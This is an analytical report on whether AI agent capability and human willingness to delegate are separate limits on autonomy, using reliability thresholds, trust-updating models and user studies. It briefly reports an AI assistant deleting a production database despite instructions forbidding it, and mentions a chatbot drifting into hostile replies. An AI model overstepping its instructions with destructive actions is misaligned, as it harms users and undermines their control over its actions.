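# Can capability and willingness to delegate be separated as limits on AI agent autonomy?

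## The two proposed limits and what separating them would mean

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Companies now sell agents that write software, handle customer requests and do research, but people still direct or approve much of what those agents do. One common explanation is that the agents are not good enough to work alone for long. The other is that they are good enough, or nearly so, but people will not hand over the work. It is less clear than the debate usually assumes that capability and willingness to delegate are separate limits, because people come to trust an agent by watching it succeed, and developers improve agents partly with data from their use.

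Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move an application from one database to another, which would take a skilled person about two hours. Models like the one the agent uses pass tests on tasks of that length. But the agent stops every few minutes to wait for approval of its next command, so the programmer has to stay at the screen instead of doing something else.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, worked much like this by default until the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, every file write and shell command needed the user's approval, so nobody could start a large job and walk away. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans would default to an automated check that reviews each action, allows the safe ones and blocks the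 risky ones.

Before the switch, the agent may have been limited by its ability, since a model that passes tests may still go wrong in this particular codebase, and the stops give the programmer a chance to catch its mistakes. The limit may instead have been the programmer, who could have changed the settings and did not. Or it may have been only the settings, if the programmer never looked at them and would have been happy to let the agent run. Usage records do not show which limit applied. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts, which could mean that they already trusted the agent and the prompts only slowed them down. But Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. Approving a command while watching the screen also does not imply a willingness to let the agent run unattended.

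### The terms

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and test such systems. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, requires only that the system have tools with which it can act. Anthropic's definition suits this question better. Under OpenAI's, a coding assistant that stops every few minutes would hardly count as an agent, so we couldn't ask what limits its autonomy as one.

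Exercised autonomy is how much an agent does in practice without human direction or approval. A coding agent that runs forty commands between approvals exercises more autonomy than one that runs two, regardless of what either could have done alone.

Capability is what an agent can do under favourable test conditions, with a self-contained task, clear instructions and a definite check of success. For example, an agent shows capability when it fixes a bug in a benchmark and an automatic test confirms the fix. Reliability, or *r*, is the probability that the agent does a given kind of task acceptably in real use. If an agent does 90 of every 100 database migrations at a firm acceptably, its *r* for migrations there is about 0.9.

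An agent can become more capable without becoming much more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It judges reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it copes with small changes in its conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it fails. These details matter when deciding what to delegate, because agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent fails on a predictable tenth of its tasks, a user can learn to hold those back and delegate the rest. If it fails on a random tenth, the user has to check all of its work to catch the failures.

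Willingness to delegate is the user's readiness to hand over a task. The user never observes *r* directly and has to act on an estimate, the believed reliability *b*, which is roughly what people mean by trust in an agent. The required reliability *t* is the lowest reliability at which handing over the task is worth it, and the user is willing when *b* is at least as high as *t*. Suppose the programmer would leave a migration unattended only if nine in ten came out right, so *t* = 0.9. The agent's true *r* is 0.95, but the programmer has seen it fail once in five attempts and puts *b* at 0.8. The programmer therefore keeps watch, even though the agent is reliable enough to be left alone. If *b* were 0.95 and *r* were 0.7, the programmer would leave the migration unattended when it needed watching.

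A person can therefore be willing to delegate in one setting but not in another without changing their opinion of the agent. The same programmer may let the agent work unsupervised on a weekend project but supervise every step on a payments system, because *t* differs between the two while *b* stays the same. People may also have no firm *b*. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues, who watched users hesitate to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

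### Measuring capability by time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In November 2026, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

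METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human working time, rather than how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. Anthropic therefore warns that METR's estimate of nearly five hours for one of Anthropic's models is not directly comparable to the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, which ran to about 42 minutes.

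An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a two-hour task, but that figure averages over tasks on which its chances differ widely. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and a quarter, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who knows only that the agent "can do two-hour tasks" therefore has good reason to keep watching it work.

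Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress has stayed exponential on some of them, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

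Agents may also perform less well in ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. A gap of that size would still mean that much of what looks like unused capability does not carry over to real work.

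### Sustainable, permitted and exercised autonomy

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "autonomy" in three senses. The autonomy an agent could sustain is how far it could go without help and still do the job acceptably. The autonomy it is permitted is how far its user and software let it go, and the autonomy it exercises is how far it actually goes. In the database example, the agent could perhaps complete the whole migration without help, but its settings permit only one command at a time, and it runs one command at a time.

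Exercised autonomy is often the lower of what an agent can sustain and what people allow it, but not always. People can let an agent run further than it can sustain, and then it does damage. An agent can also go further than its user allowed. In a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, the AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, because nothing in the software enforced them. An agent may also fall short of both limits by stopping to ask a question when nobody required it to, and Anthropic trains its models to do this when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic therefore calls exercised autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

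Permitted autonomy also differs from willingness. A default setting can limit an agent to one command at a time even when its user would allow more. Company administrators can also fix the permission mode for everyone or turn auto mode off, and the agent will then stop even if the employee's *b* is far above *t*.

### The two pure views

On the pure capability view, agents work under supervision because they cannot yet do the work without it. If they could, people would hand it over almost at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He dismissed slow adoption as an explanation, calling it "cope", and argued that the models of that time lacked the abilities that most jobs need.

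On the pure willingness view, models can already do far more than people ask of them, and the remaining task is to get people to hand over real work. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) comes close to this view and defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) urges governments to help close that gap. Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" for a narrower gap, between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise.

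Hardly anyone holds the willingness view in a pure form. OpenAI blames lack of access and skill as well as lack of incentive. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, emphasizes building more useful products, which is closer to blaming the settings than the user. OpenAI also measures the overhang more loosely than it defines it. It compares heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones, and concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do.

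### Three senses of "separable"

Whether capability and willingness to delegate are separate limits depends on what "separate" means, which could be at least three things. Two factors may be distinct in meaning, so that the first can be defined without mentioning the second. One may be able to change while the other stays the same. Or they may be distinguishable in the evidence, so that someone who sees the outcome can tell which factor produced it.

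Height and weight are fully separable in some senses but only partly in another. They mean different things, and a ruler and a scale measure them separately. But while weight can change without height, as when an adult gains ten kilos, height rarely changes much without weight, since a child who grows thirty centimetres also gets heavier.

Supply and demand pose a different problem. Again the meanings are distinct, since supply is how much sellers would offer at each price and demand is how much buyers would take. Each can change alone. A frost, for example, can ruin a coffee harvest without changing how much coffee people want. But suppose an observer has only sales records, which show that both the price of coffee and the quantity sold have risen. Demand must have risen, but the observer can't tell whether supply rose, fell or stayed the same without knowing how strongly sellers respond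 to price. Economists call this the problem of identification, which is finding evidence that distinguishes one cause from another that changes with it. The frost helps because it changes supply but not demand, so an observer can use the new price and quantity to learn how buyers respond to price.

Capability and willingness look distinct under the definitions above. Capability is a matter of test results, while willingness depends on how the user's estimate compares with a standard that varies with the stakes. But the distinction rests on a definition of "autonomy" that not everyone shares. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. In that sense autonomy is itself a capability, so a user's reluctance cannot limit it and the capability view is true by definition. Anthropic instead treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment.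 It also cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. This is nearly the opposite of Lassiter and Bent's view, because an agent's level then depends on what the human does. So some of the disagreement is about definitions, though I doubt that agreeing on them would reconcile Patel and OpenAI.

Capability and willingness can easily change independently over a short period. A developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, which changes capability before users have formed an opinion of the new model. A user who moves from a test project to a live one becomes less willing to delegate, even though the model is the same. Over months, the two are harder to separate. A better agent builds up a better record, which raises *b*. Wider use gives the developer more to learn from, and a redesigned product can change both what the agent gets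 right and what people let it do. Capability and willingness may then change together, as height and weight do in a growing child but usually not in an adult.

If an agent runs for longer this year than last, the cause may be a better model, a more trusting user, a new default setting, or users who bring it different work. Anthropic found that one such increase was smooth across several model releases and took this as a sign that capability was not the only cause. But the smoothness alone does not show which of the other causes contributed.

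People on both sides confuse these senses of separation. The example of supply and demand shows that two inferences are mistaken. One is that because ability and trust are different things, one of them must be the real limit in any given case, and usage will show which. The other is that because nobody can tell the two apart in the data, the distinction is empty. A manager choosing between paying for a better model and training the staff needs to know whether one factor can change without the other, while a forecaster extending a trend in agent use needs to know which factor produced it. Anyone who claims that capability and willingness are separate limits therefore has to show that they are different things, that one can change without the other, and that the data can tell them apart. For the coding agent that stops every few minutes, the first two could be true and its programmer could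 still be unable to say why it stopped.

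## When one factor can be called the limit

Whether the programmer should leave the agent alone depends on what a success would save and what a failure would cost. Let *G* be the gain if the agent does the task acceptably, *L* the loss if it does not, and *k* the cost of checking the result, with doing the task by hand counted as zero. The agent succeeds with probability *r*, so handing over the task pays on average when

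*rG* − (1 − *r*)*L* − *k* ≥ 0.

Moving the terms in *r* to one side gives *r*(*G* + *L*) ≥ *L* + *k*. The required reliability is therefore

*t* = (*L* + *k*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that in a job smaller than the two-hour migration, a successful run saves the programmer 30 minutes, a failed run takes 270 minutes to repair, and checking takes no time. Then *t* = 270/300 = 0.9. If an undo function that restores the old database cuts the repair time to 30 minutes, *t* falls to 30/60 = 0.5. An agent that succeeds six times in ten is far too unreliable without the undo function and reliable enough with it, although neither the agent nor the programmer's opinion of it has changed.

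Time spent checking the agent's work raises *t*. If the programmer spends 15 minutes inspecting each result and the inspection prevents no damage, *t* goes from 0.9 to 0.95. If inspection takes longer than the 30 minutes saved, *t* exceeds 1, and even a perfect agent is not worth using. A check usually prevents some damage, though, which lowers *L*. A ten-minute check that cuts the average loss from 270 minutes to 60 brings *t* down to 70/90, or about 0.78. If the same check takes 25 minutes, *t* is about 0.94, which is worse than the 0.9 without checking.

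Any value the user gets from doing the task personally also has to be subtracted from *G*. A programmer who enjoys migrations, or wants to learn how the new database is laid out, loses something by delegating. If that is worth 20 of the 30 minutes, *t* rises to 0.96, and if it is worth all 30, *t* reaches 1. Such a person may keep the work even if they judge the agent accurately.

The time spent checking an agent's work can matter more than the agent's skill. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, describes a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's drafts and does the task by hand if none is satisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts the expert's time at 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes for a review. A bad draft wastes only the review time, because the expert then does what they would have done anyway. So *G* = 404, *L* = 0 and *k* = 109, which makes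 *t* about 0.27 if review catches every bad draft. If errors that slip through add another 404 minutes per failure on average, *t* is about 0.63.

By the same figures, the workflow can never be more than about 3.7 times as fast as working by hand, even with a model that is always right and answers instantly, because the expert still reviews every output. For GPT-5, *Counting the Bandages* puts the speedup from a single try at 1.12 if the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch and at up to 3.56 if repairs take no time. A better model brings the speedup closer to the 3.7 limit, but only faster review can raise that limit.

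### Supervision as a third option

A user usually has options between doing a task by hand and leaving it entirely to an agent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The threshold applies to the probability that the user wanted the meeting scheduled, which is different from the probability that the program would schedule it correctly. Giving LookOut the option of asking the user splits this threshold into two. Doing nothing is best below the lower one, acting is best above the higher one, and asking is best in between.

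Delegating to a coding agent works the same way. Suppose a programmer who supervises the agent saves 10 minutes when it succeeds and loses 10 when it fails, because they catch the failure early. If the agent succeeds with probability *r*, supervising it saves 20*r* − 10 minutes on average, and leaving it alone saves 300*r* − 270. The programmer does best by working by hand when *r* is below 0.5, supervising when it is between 0.5 and about 0.93, and leaving the agent alone when it is higher. The threshold for leaving the agent alone rises from 0.9 to about 0.93 because the alternative is now supervision, which saves more time than working by hand at that success rate. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

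A programmer who constantly supervises a capable agent is therefore not necessarily being timid, but may be. For example, a programmer who puts *b* at 0.8 for an agent whose *r* is 0.95 would choose to supervise it, even though its *r* is high enough to leave it unsupervised.

### Whose required reliability?

The person who decides may not bear the whole loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, and an employer who cares more about the outcome and less about the worker's effort. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing the task by hand subtracts 2.5 from the worker's payoff, manual work is worth 2.0 to the worker and delegating without a check is worth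 3.1. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and counts the worker's effort at three tenths, so the employer gets 6.75 from the manual work and 4.9 from the delegated work.

The worker would delegate to any AI that succeeds more than about 57% of the time, while the employer would want about 72%. So an administrator may lock down an agent's permissions because the firm's *t* is higher, even if the administrator and the employee agree on how good the agent is.

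### Ability limits and trust limits

A limiting factor is one whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would raise exercised autonomy. Taken literally, this definition implies that ability could never limit delegation, which is absurd. The user acts on *b*, so raising *r* while *b* stays fixed changes how the delegated work turns out but not whether the user delegates it.

A better test is whether the user would delegate if they knew the agent's actual reliability. Suppose a programmer requires a reliability *t* of 0.9, the agent's actual reliability *r* is 0.7, and the programmer's estimate of it, *b*, is 0.6. Correcting the estimate to 0.7 would not change the decision, so ability is the limit, and the programmer is right to refuse. If *r* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.8, the programmer would delegate once the estimate was corrected, so trust is the limit. If *b* is above *t* and *r* is below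 it, the programmer over-delegates.

The test gives one answer for each task only when *t* is fixed. An agent with *r* = 0.7 is not good enough at *t* = 0.9, but is more than good enough if an undo function lowers *t* to 0.5. Whether an agent is good enough always depends on the stakes and on how much effort checking takes. One person thinking of a payments system and another thinking of a weekend project can therefore make opposite claims about the same model and both be right. I suspect this explains a fair amount of the disagreement between the capability view and the willingness view.

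The threshold also makes usage a poor gauge of progress. In Huang and colleagues' model, the value of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is all or nothing, and a tiny change in ability can flip it. When they add a cost that grows with reliance, a band of partial delegation appears between the two extremes. A large improvement in ability can also leave usage unchanged. A new model could raise *r* from 0.6 to 0.85, and a user with *t* = 0.9 and accurate beliefs would still delegate nothing. An observer who saw usage stay flat might conclude that ability had not been the limit, although it was and still is.

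### How the two factors combine

It is easier to tell which factor limits autonomy on one task than across a whole firm or a whole year. Even for one task, the answer depends on how capability and willingness to delegate combine, and two simple rules for combining them give very different answers.

Under a minimum rule, the lower factor sets the result. If an agent can sustain 40 minutes of acceptable work but its settings stop it after 10, it runs for 10. Doubling the permitted time would double the run, while doubling what the agent can sustain would change nothing. Only one factor is the limit unless the two are equal, and then raising either alone has no effect.

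Under a product rule, neither factor is *the* limit, because raising either one raises the total. For example, if users hand over half of their tasks and the agent finishes half of those without help, it does a quarter of all tasks by itself, and improving either share would increase that. One improvement can still help more than the other. If users hand over 90% of tasks and the agent finishes 30% of them, raising the share finished by ten points adds 9 points to the total, while raising the share handed over by ten points adds only 3.

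Either rule can describe the same firm, depending on how well its staff choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose there are 100 tasks, the agent can do 50 of them, and staff hand over 50. If they pick exactly the ones it can do, it completes 50, as the minimum rule predicts. If they choose without regard to what it can do, it completes about 25, as the product rule predicts. If they pick only tasks it can't do, it completes none. The right rule therefore depends on how closely *b* follows *r* from task to task, which cannot be determined from the average level of trust. In this example, training staff who choose without regard to the agent's abilities could raise its output from about 25 tasks to 50, even if they trusted it no more and it did not improve.

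### Dividing the credit

Suppose that over a year both shares rise from 0.5 to 0.8, so that their product rises from 0.25 to 0.64. How much of that 0.39 gain came from the better agent depends on which share rose first. If the agent improved first, its improvement raised the product from 0.25 to 0.40, a gain of 0.15, and the extra delegation added the other 0.24. If delegation rose first, the two contributions are swapped. Either way, the first change accounts for 38% of the gain and the second for 62%, even though both shares rose by the same amount. If they rose together, there is no order to use in dividing the gain.

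Geneticists have argued about this for decades. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues that if two men both lay bricks, counting the bricks fairly measures each man's contribution, but if one lays bricks and the other mixes mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of brick with the volume of mortar. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

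An unattended migration needs both an agent that can do the work and a person who lets it, so no percentage of the finished migration belongs to either, as with the wall and the mortar. But if bricks are piled up and the mortar has run out, the lack of mortar is delaying the wall. Lewontin's objection rules out dividing credit between factors that interact, but not claims about what more of one factor would do. The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1988 paper *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* drew a related distinction between how much a cause contributed and how much difference it made.

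Lewontin also separates two problems that people confuse. One is finding which of two alternative causes lies behind a particular case, as when a doctor asks whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene. The other is dividing up the effect of causes that act together. The test with corrected beliefs addresses the first problem. It sorts refused tasks into those held back by a lack of ability and those held back by a lack of trust. A firm that could run the test on each of 100 refusals could fairly report that a lack of ability was the limit in 60 of them. Lewontin's objection does not apply to that count of cases, but if the factors multiply, it does apply to a claim that ability explains 60% of the growth in autonomy.

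Statistics on variation in autonomy can't show that one factor is the limit, because they depend on who is in the sample. Suppose everyone at one firm uses the same model but staff choose their own permissions, while another firm fixes the permissions and lets staff choose their model. Differences between models would explain none of the variation in autonomy at the first firm and might explain most of it at the second, even if agents and people responded to each other in exactly the same way at both. Lewontin makes the same point about genetics. If all members of a population carried the same genes, the genetic variance would be zero, however much the genes mattered.

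Lewontin allows an exception for causes whose effects add, because each then makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, and the order in which they change does not matter. Someone who wants to assign each factor a share could apply this to factors that multiply, since a product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale. In the example, each factor multiplied the result by 1.6, whichever moved first, and together they raised it from 0.25 to 0.64. This is a sound way to divide proportional growth if the product rule holds over the whole range and changing one factor leaves the other unchanged. The second condition is doubtful here, since people tend to hand over more when the agent improves.

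Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. He thought such a table was impossible to get for human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. This is easier with agents, because a developer can give the same model to thousands of users, or several models to the same user.

### Reliability is not a benchmark score

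All of this takes *r* as known, and people who argue that agents are good enough usually estimate it from a benchmark score, which measures capability and can be far from *r*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. If it held for an agent with a score of 60%, the agent's *r* for "fixes the issue in a form the project will accept" would be nearer 0.3. At *t* = 0.5, using the score as *r* would wrongly favour delegation.

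The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the measured gap is probably out of date. METR also declined to call it a fundamental limit of capability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. A low *r* can come from a model that lacks the ability, or from instructions and tools that fail to bring it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the linguist's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a given occasion. A model may fail because of the prompt format, just as a child may fail a psychological test because of how the question is worded. A single failure or success therefore does not prove whether a model has the capacity.

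The "reliability" that Rabanser and colleagues measure is not *r*, because they designed it to be independent of the success rate. For instance, they score consistency by running each task five times, and an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency on it. The small gains in reliability they found, moderate on a simulated customer service desk and barely any on a test of general assistant tasks, therefore don't by themselves show that agents are unready. Their measures relate to different parts of the delegation rule. Consistency and well-placed confidence help a user form an accurate *b* for each task, severity of harm affects *L*, and sensitivity to rewording, which varied a lot between models, affects whether an *r* from one setting carries over to another.

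Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability. They accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but deny that current models are close to that on realistic tasks. Their results suggest that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and on the general assistant tasks the most recent models were no better at giving higher confidence to the answers they got right.

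High scores on easy questions leave the same gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question. The researchers selected questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on ordinary easy questions. The test also did not involve agents, since each question needed one answer and no tools. Still, the drop shows why a user who wants a job done every morning should not take *r* from a single-try score.

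For agents the gap should widen with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of finishing 50 steps correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To reach 0.9 over 50 steps it would need about 0.998 per step. These figures assume errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, which is too pessimistic for agents that test their own work. An agent that notices and fixes half of its errors would finish about 78% of the time, and one that fixes nine in ten about 95%. So a modest gain in catching errors can raise *r* on long tasks more than a large gain on any single step, but it would barely show up on a benchmark of short tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case of small errors growing, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot drifted into hostile and bizarre replies during long conversations in 2023. Microsoft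 responded by capping the length of conversations.

Supervision hides this compounding. If the programmer checks the work every ten steps and corrects any errors, each stretch starts with no earlier errors, and the agent gets through about 90% of the stretches without making one. Left alone for all 50 steps, the same agent has a 61% chance of making no errors. The programmer who supervises it therefore learns how reliable it is over ten steps, but much less about how it would do unsupervised.

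## How a record of success becomes trust

A user who watches an agent work has to turn the record of its results into an estimate *b* before deciding what to delegate. The estimate can be wrong because the user learns slowly or because the record is misleading. Even an accurate, high estimate does not always lead to delegation.

### Learning from successes and failures

The Beta–Binomial model gives the estimate that a perfectly rational person would hold after a series of successes and failures. It treats the person's starting opinion as if it came from earlier attempts, of which *α* succeeded and *β* failed. After *s* further successes and *f* further failures, the estimate is

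*b* = (*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*).

The sum *α* + *β* measures how firmly a person holds their starting opinion. Someone who starts from 4 imagined successes and 1 failure puts *b* at 0.8, and so does someone who starts from 40 and 10. But the second person, who starts from 50 imagined attempts instead of 5, needs ten times as much evidence to change their estimate by the same amount.

The programmer who has seen the agent fail once in five migrations requires *t* = 0.9. If the programmer has no other evidence about the agent, *α* = 4 and *β* = 1. If the next five migrations all succeed, *b* rises from 0.8 to 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 and finally 0.9, and the programmer can leave the agent alone.

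One failure after that lowers *b* to 9/11, or about 0.82, and nine successes in a row bring it back to 0.9. In general, a user whose estimate is exactly at *t* needs *t*/(1 − *t*) successes to make up for one failure. That is 9 when *t* is 0.9 and 99 when *t* is 0.99, so even an excellent agent needs a long record for high-stakes work.

Suppose the programmer moves *b* only half as far after each result as the rule prescribes. After five successes *b* is about 0.86, and it takes 16 successes in a row, instead of 5, to reach 0.9. Halving the adjustments more than triples the number of successes needed, because each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. If the agent's true *r* was 0.95 all along, the programmer has supervised eleven extra migrations unnecessarily.

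Slow learning can also keep a lucky streak from misleading the programmer. An agent with an *r* of 0.7 would succeed five times in a row about one time in six, but sixteen times in a row only about one time in 300.

### Earlier research on trust in automation

Psychologists studied these questions in industrial control rooms long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic controls that sometimes developed faults. The operators' trust in the controls fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. They tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than their own skill.

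John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review drew this work together. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, summarise its view that trust depends on a system's performance, process and purpose, or roughly what it does, how it works and why it exists. The review also introduced the idea of appropriate reliance, which means using automation when it is capable and not otherwise. In this report's terms, people rely appropriately if they delegate when *r* is at least *t* and refuse otherwise.

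In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a less forgiving pattern, which they called "algorithm aversion". They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it did better than the human alternative. Someone who reacts this way would need many more than nine successes to regain trust after one failure.

### Measuring how fast people learn

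Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people's estimates of an AI change with experience. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer. The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the researchers balanced the order of the three tasks across participants. After each question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

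To compare these estimates with the Beta–Binomial rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their starting opinion, so before each task they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two beliefs equals 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). Someone who starts at 0.8 and would move to 0.83 after a right answer or 0.67 after a wrong one has a gap of about a sixth, so *α* + *β* is 5, as it was for the programmer.

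Participants moved in the right direction after each result, but only 0.52 times as far as the rule prescribed. This analysis kept only 3,430 updates because many answers to the hypothetical questions were inconsistent. More lenient analyses gave 0.47 to 0.49. The prescribed step came from participants' own predictions, so the result partly means that people moved about half as far as they had said they would.

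Ten questions per task are too few to show whether people eventually catch up with the ideal observer. The half-speed programmer does, because each step closes part of the remaining gap. But someone who always made exactly half of the ideal observer's total movement would start at 0.8 and never get past 0.9, however many successes they saw. That person might never delegate a task with *t* = 0.95 to an agent that never fails, whereas the half-speed programmer would only delegate it later.

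This slowness can coexist with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to errors. The 0.52 figure averages over reactions to right and wrong answers, so it could include a strong reaction to errors and a weak one to successes. People may also hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, which would raise *t* without changing *b*.

### Trust that carries over between tasks

Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues' rational benchmark, a complete reset between tasks, is too strict. The same system was apparently doing all three tasks, so its performance on one was some evidence about the others.

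Part of the correlation could also reflect personality. People with more general trust in automation gave higher starting estimates, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale, and they would tend to do so in every task. The AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted the participant's starting estimate for the next, which is better evidence for carry-over. Personality cannot explain this because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. Once they accounted for the participant's own estimate for the earlier task, actual accuracy did not improve the prediction, which suggests that it affected later tasks only by changing what people believed.

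Carry-over makes it harder to delegate the right tasks. In the earlier example, where the agent can do 50 of 100 tasks, staff got the most out of it when they knew which 50. Someone who judges an agent's database work partly by how well it drafted emails will hand over some tasks it can't do and keep others it can. Doubts can even spread between systems. Richardson and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

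Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students' trust varied by task. On five-point scales, trust was lowest (3.10) for drafting and sending an email to a professor, and the wish to approve the action first was strongest (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. The researchers suggest that the students hesitated over actions that other people would see and that nobody could undo.

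The two studies probably measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked for the chance of a correct answer, which is *b*. Students asked how much they trusted an agent to email a professor were probably also thinking about the harm a bad email could do, which raises *t*. People could therefore carry their estimate of an agent's skill from task to task and still be much more careful with some tasks than others. The student study can't settle this because it is small, with one email task and a single question for each attitude.

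Some students also regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, even when its work was good, which the authors call delegation regret. For these users, doing a task acceptably includes staying within what they authorised. They may therefore record a failure when an agent sends a perfect email without asking, even if the developer records a success.

### From belief to handing over work

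In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, raising a participant's estimate of the AI from 50% to 90% roughly doubled the odds that they would let it answer. Among participants with the same estimate, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, much as Lee and Moray's operators had. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on an AI depends more on what they believe about it than on how it performs. Performance was not irrelevant, though, since participants delegated more on travel and pictures, where the AI was better, than on grammar.

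The rule from the previous section predicts a sudden switch when *b* passes *t*, but participants' responses changed gradually on average. The average would still be gradual if each person switched suddenly but at a different threshold. Some choices may also have been careless, since a wrong answer cost participants only part of a small bonus.

The experiment's design limits what it shows about agents. Participants could only accept the AI's answer or give their own, whereas the programmer can also supervise the agent. The AI was always bad at grammar and good at pictures, so the effect of its accuracy can't be fully separated from the effect of the kind of task. Participants also saw how the AI had done even on questions they answered themselves, but a programmer who does a migration by hand doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded, so a wrong belief about the agent can persist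 because nobody tests it.

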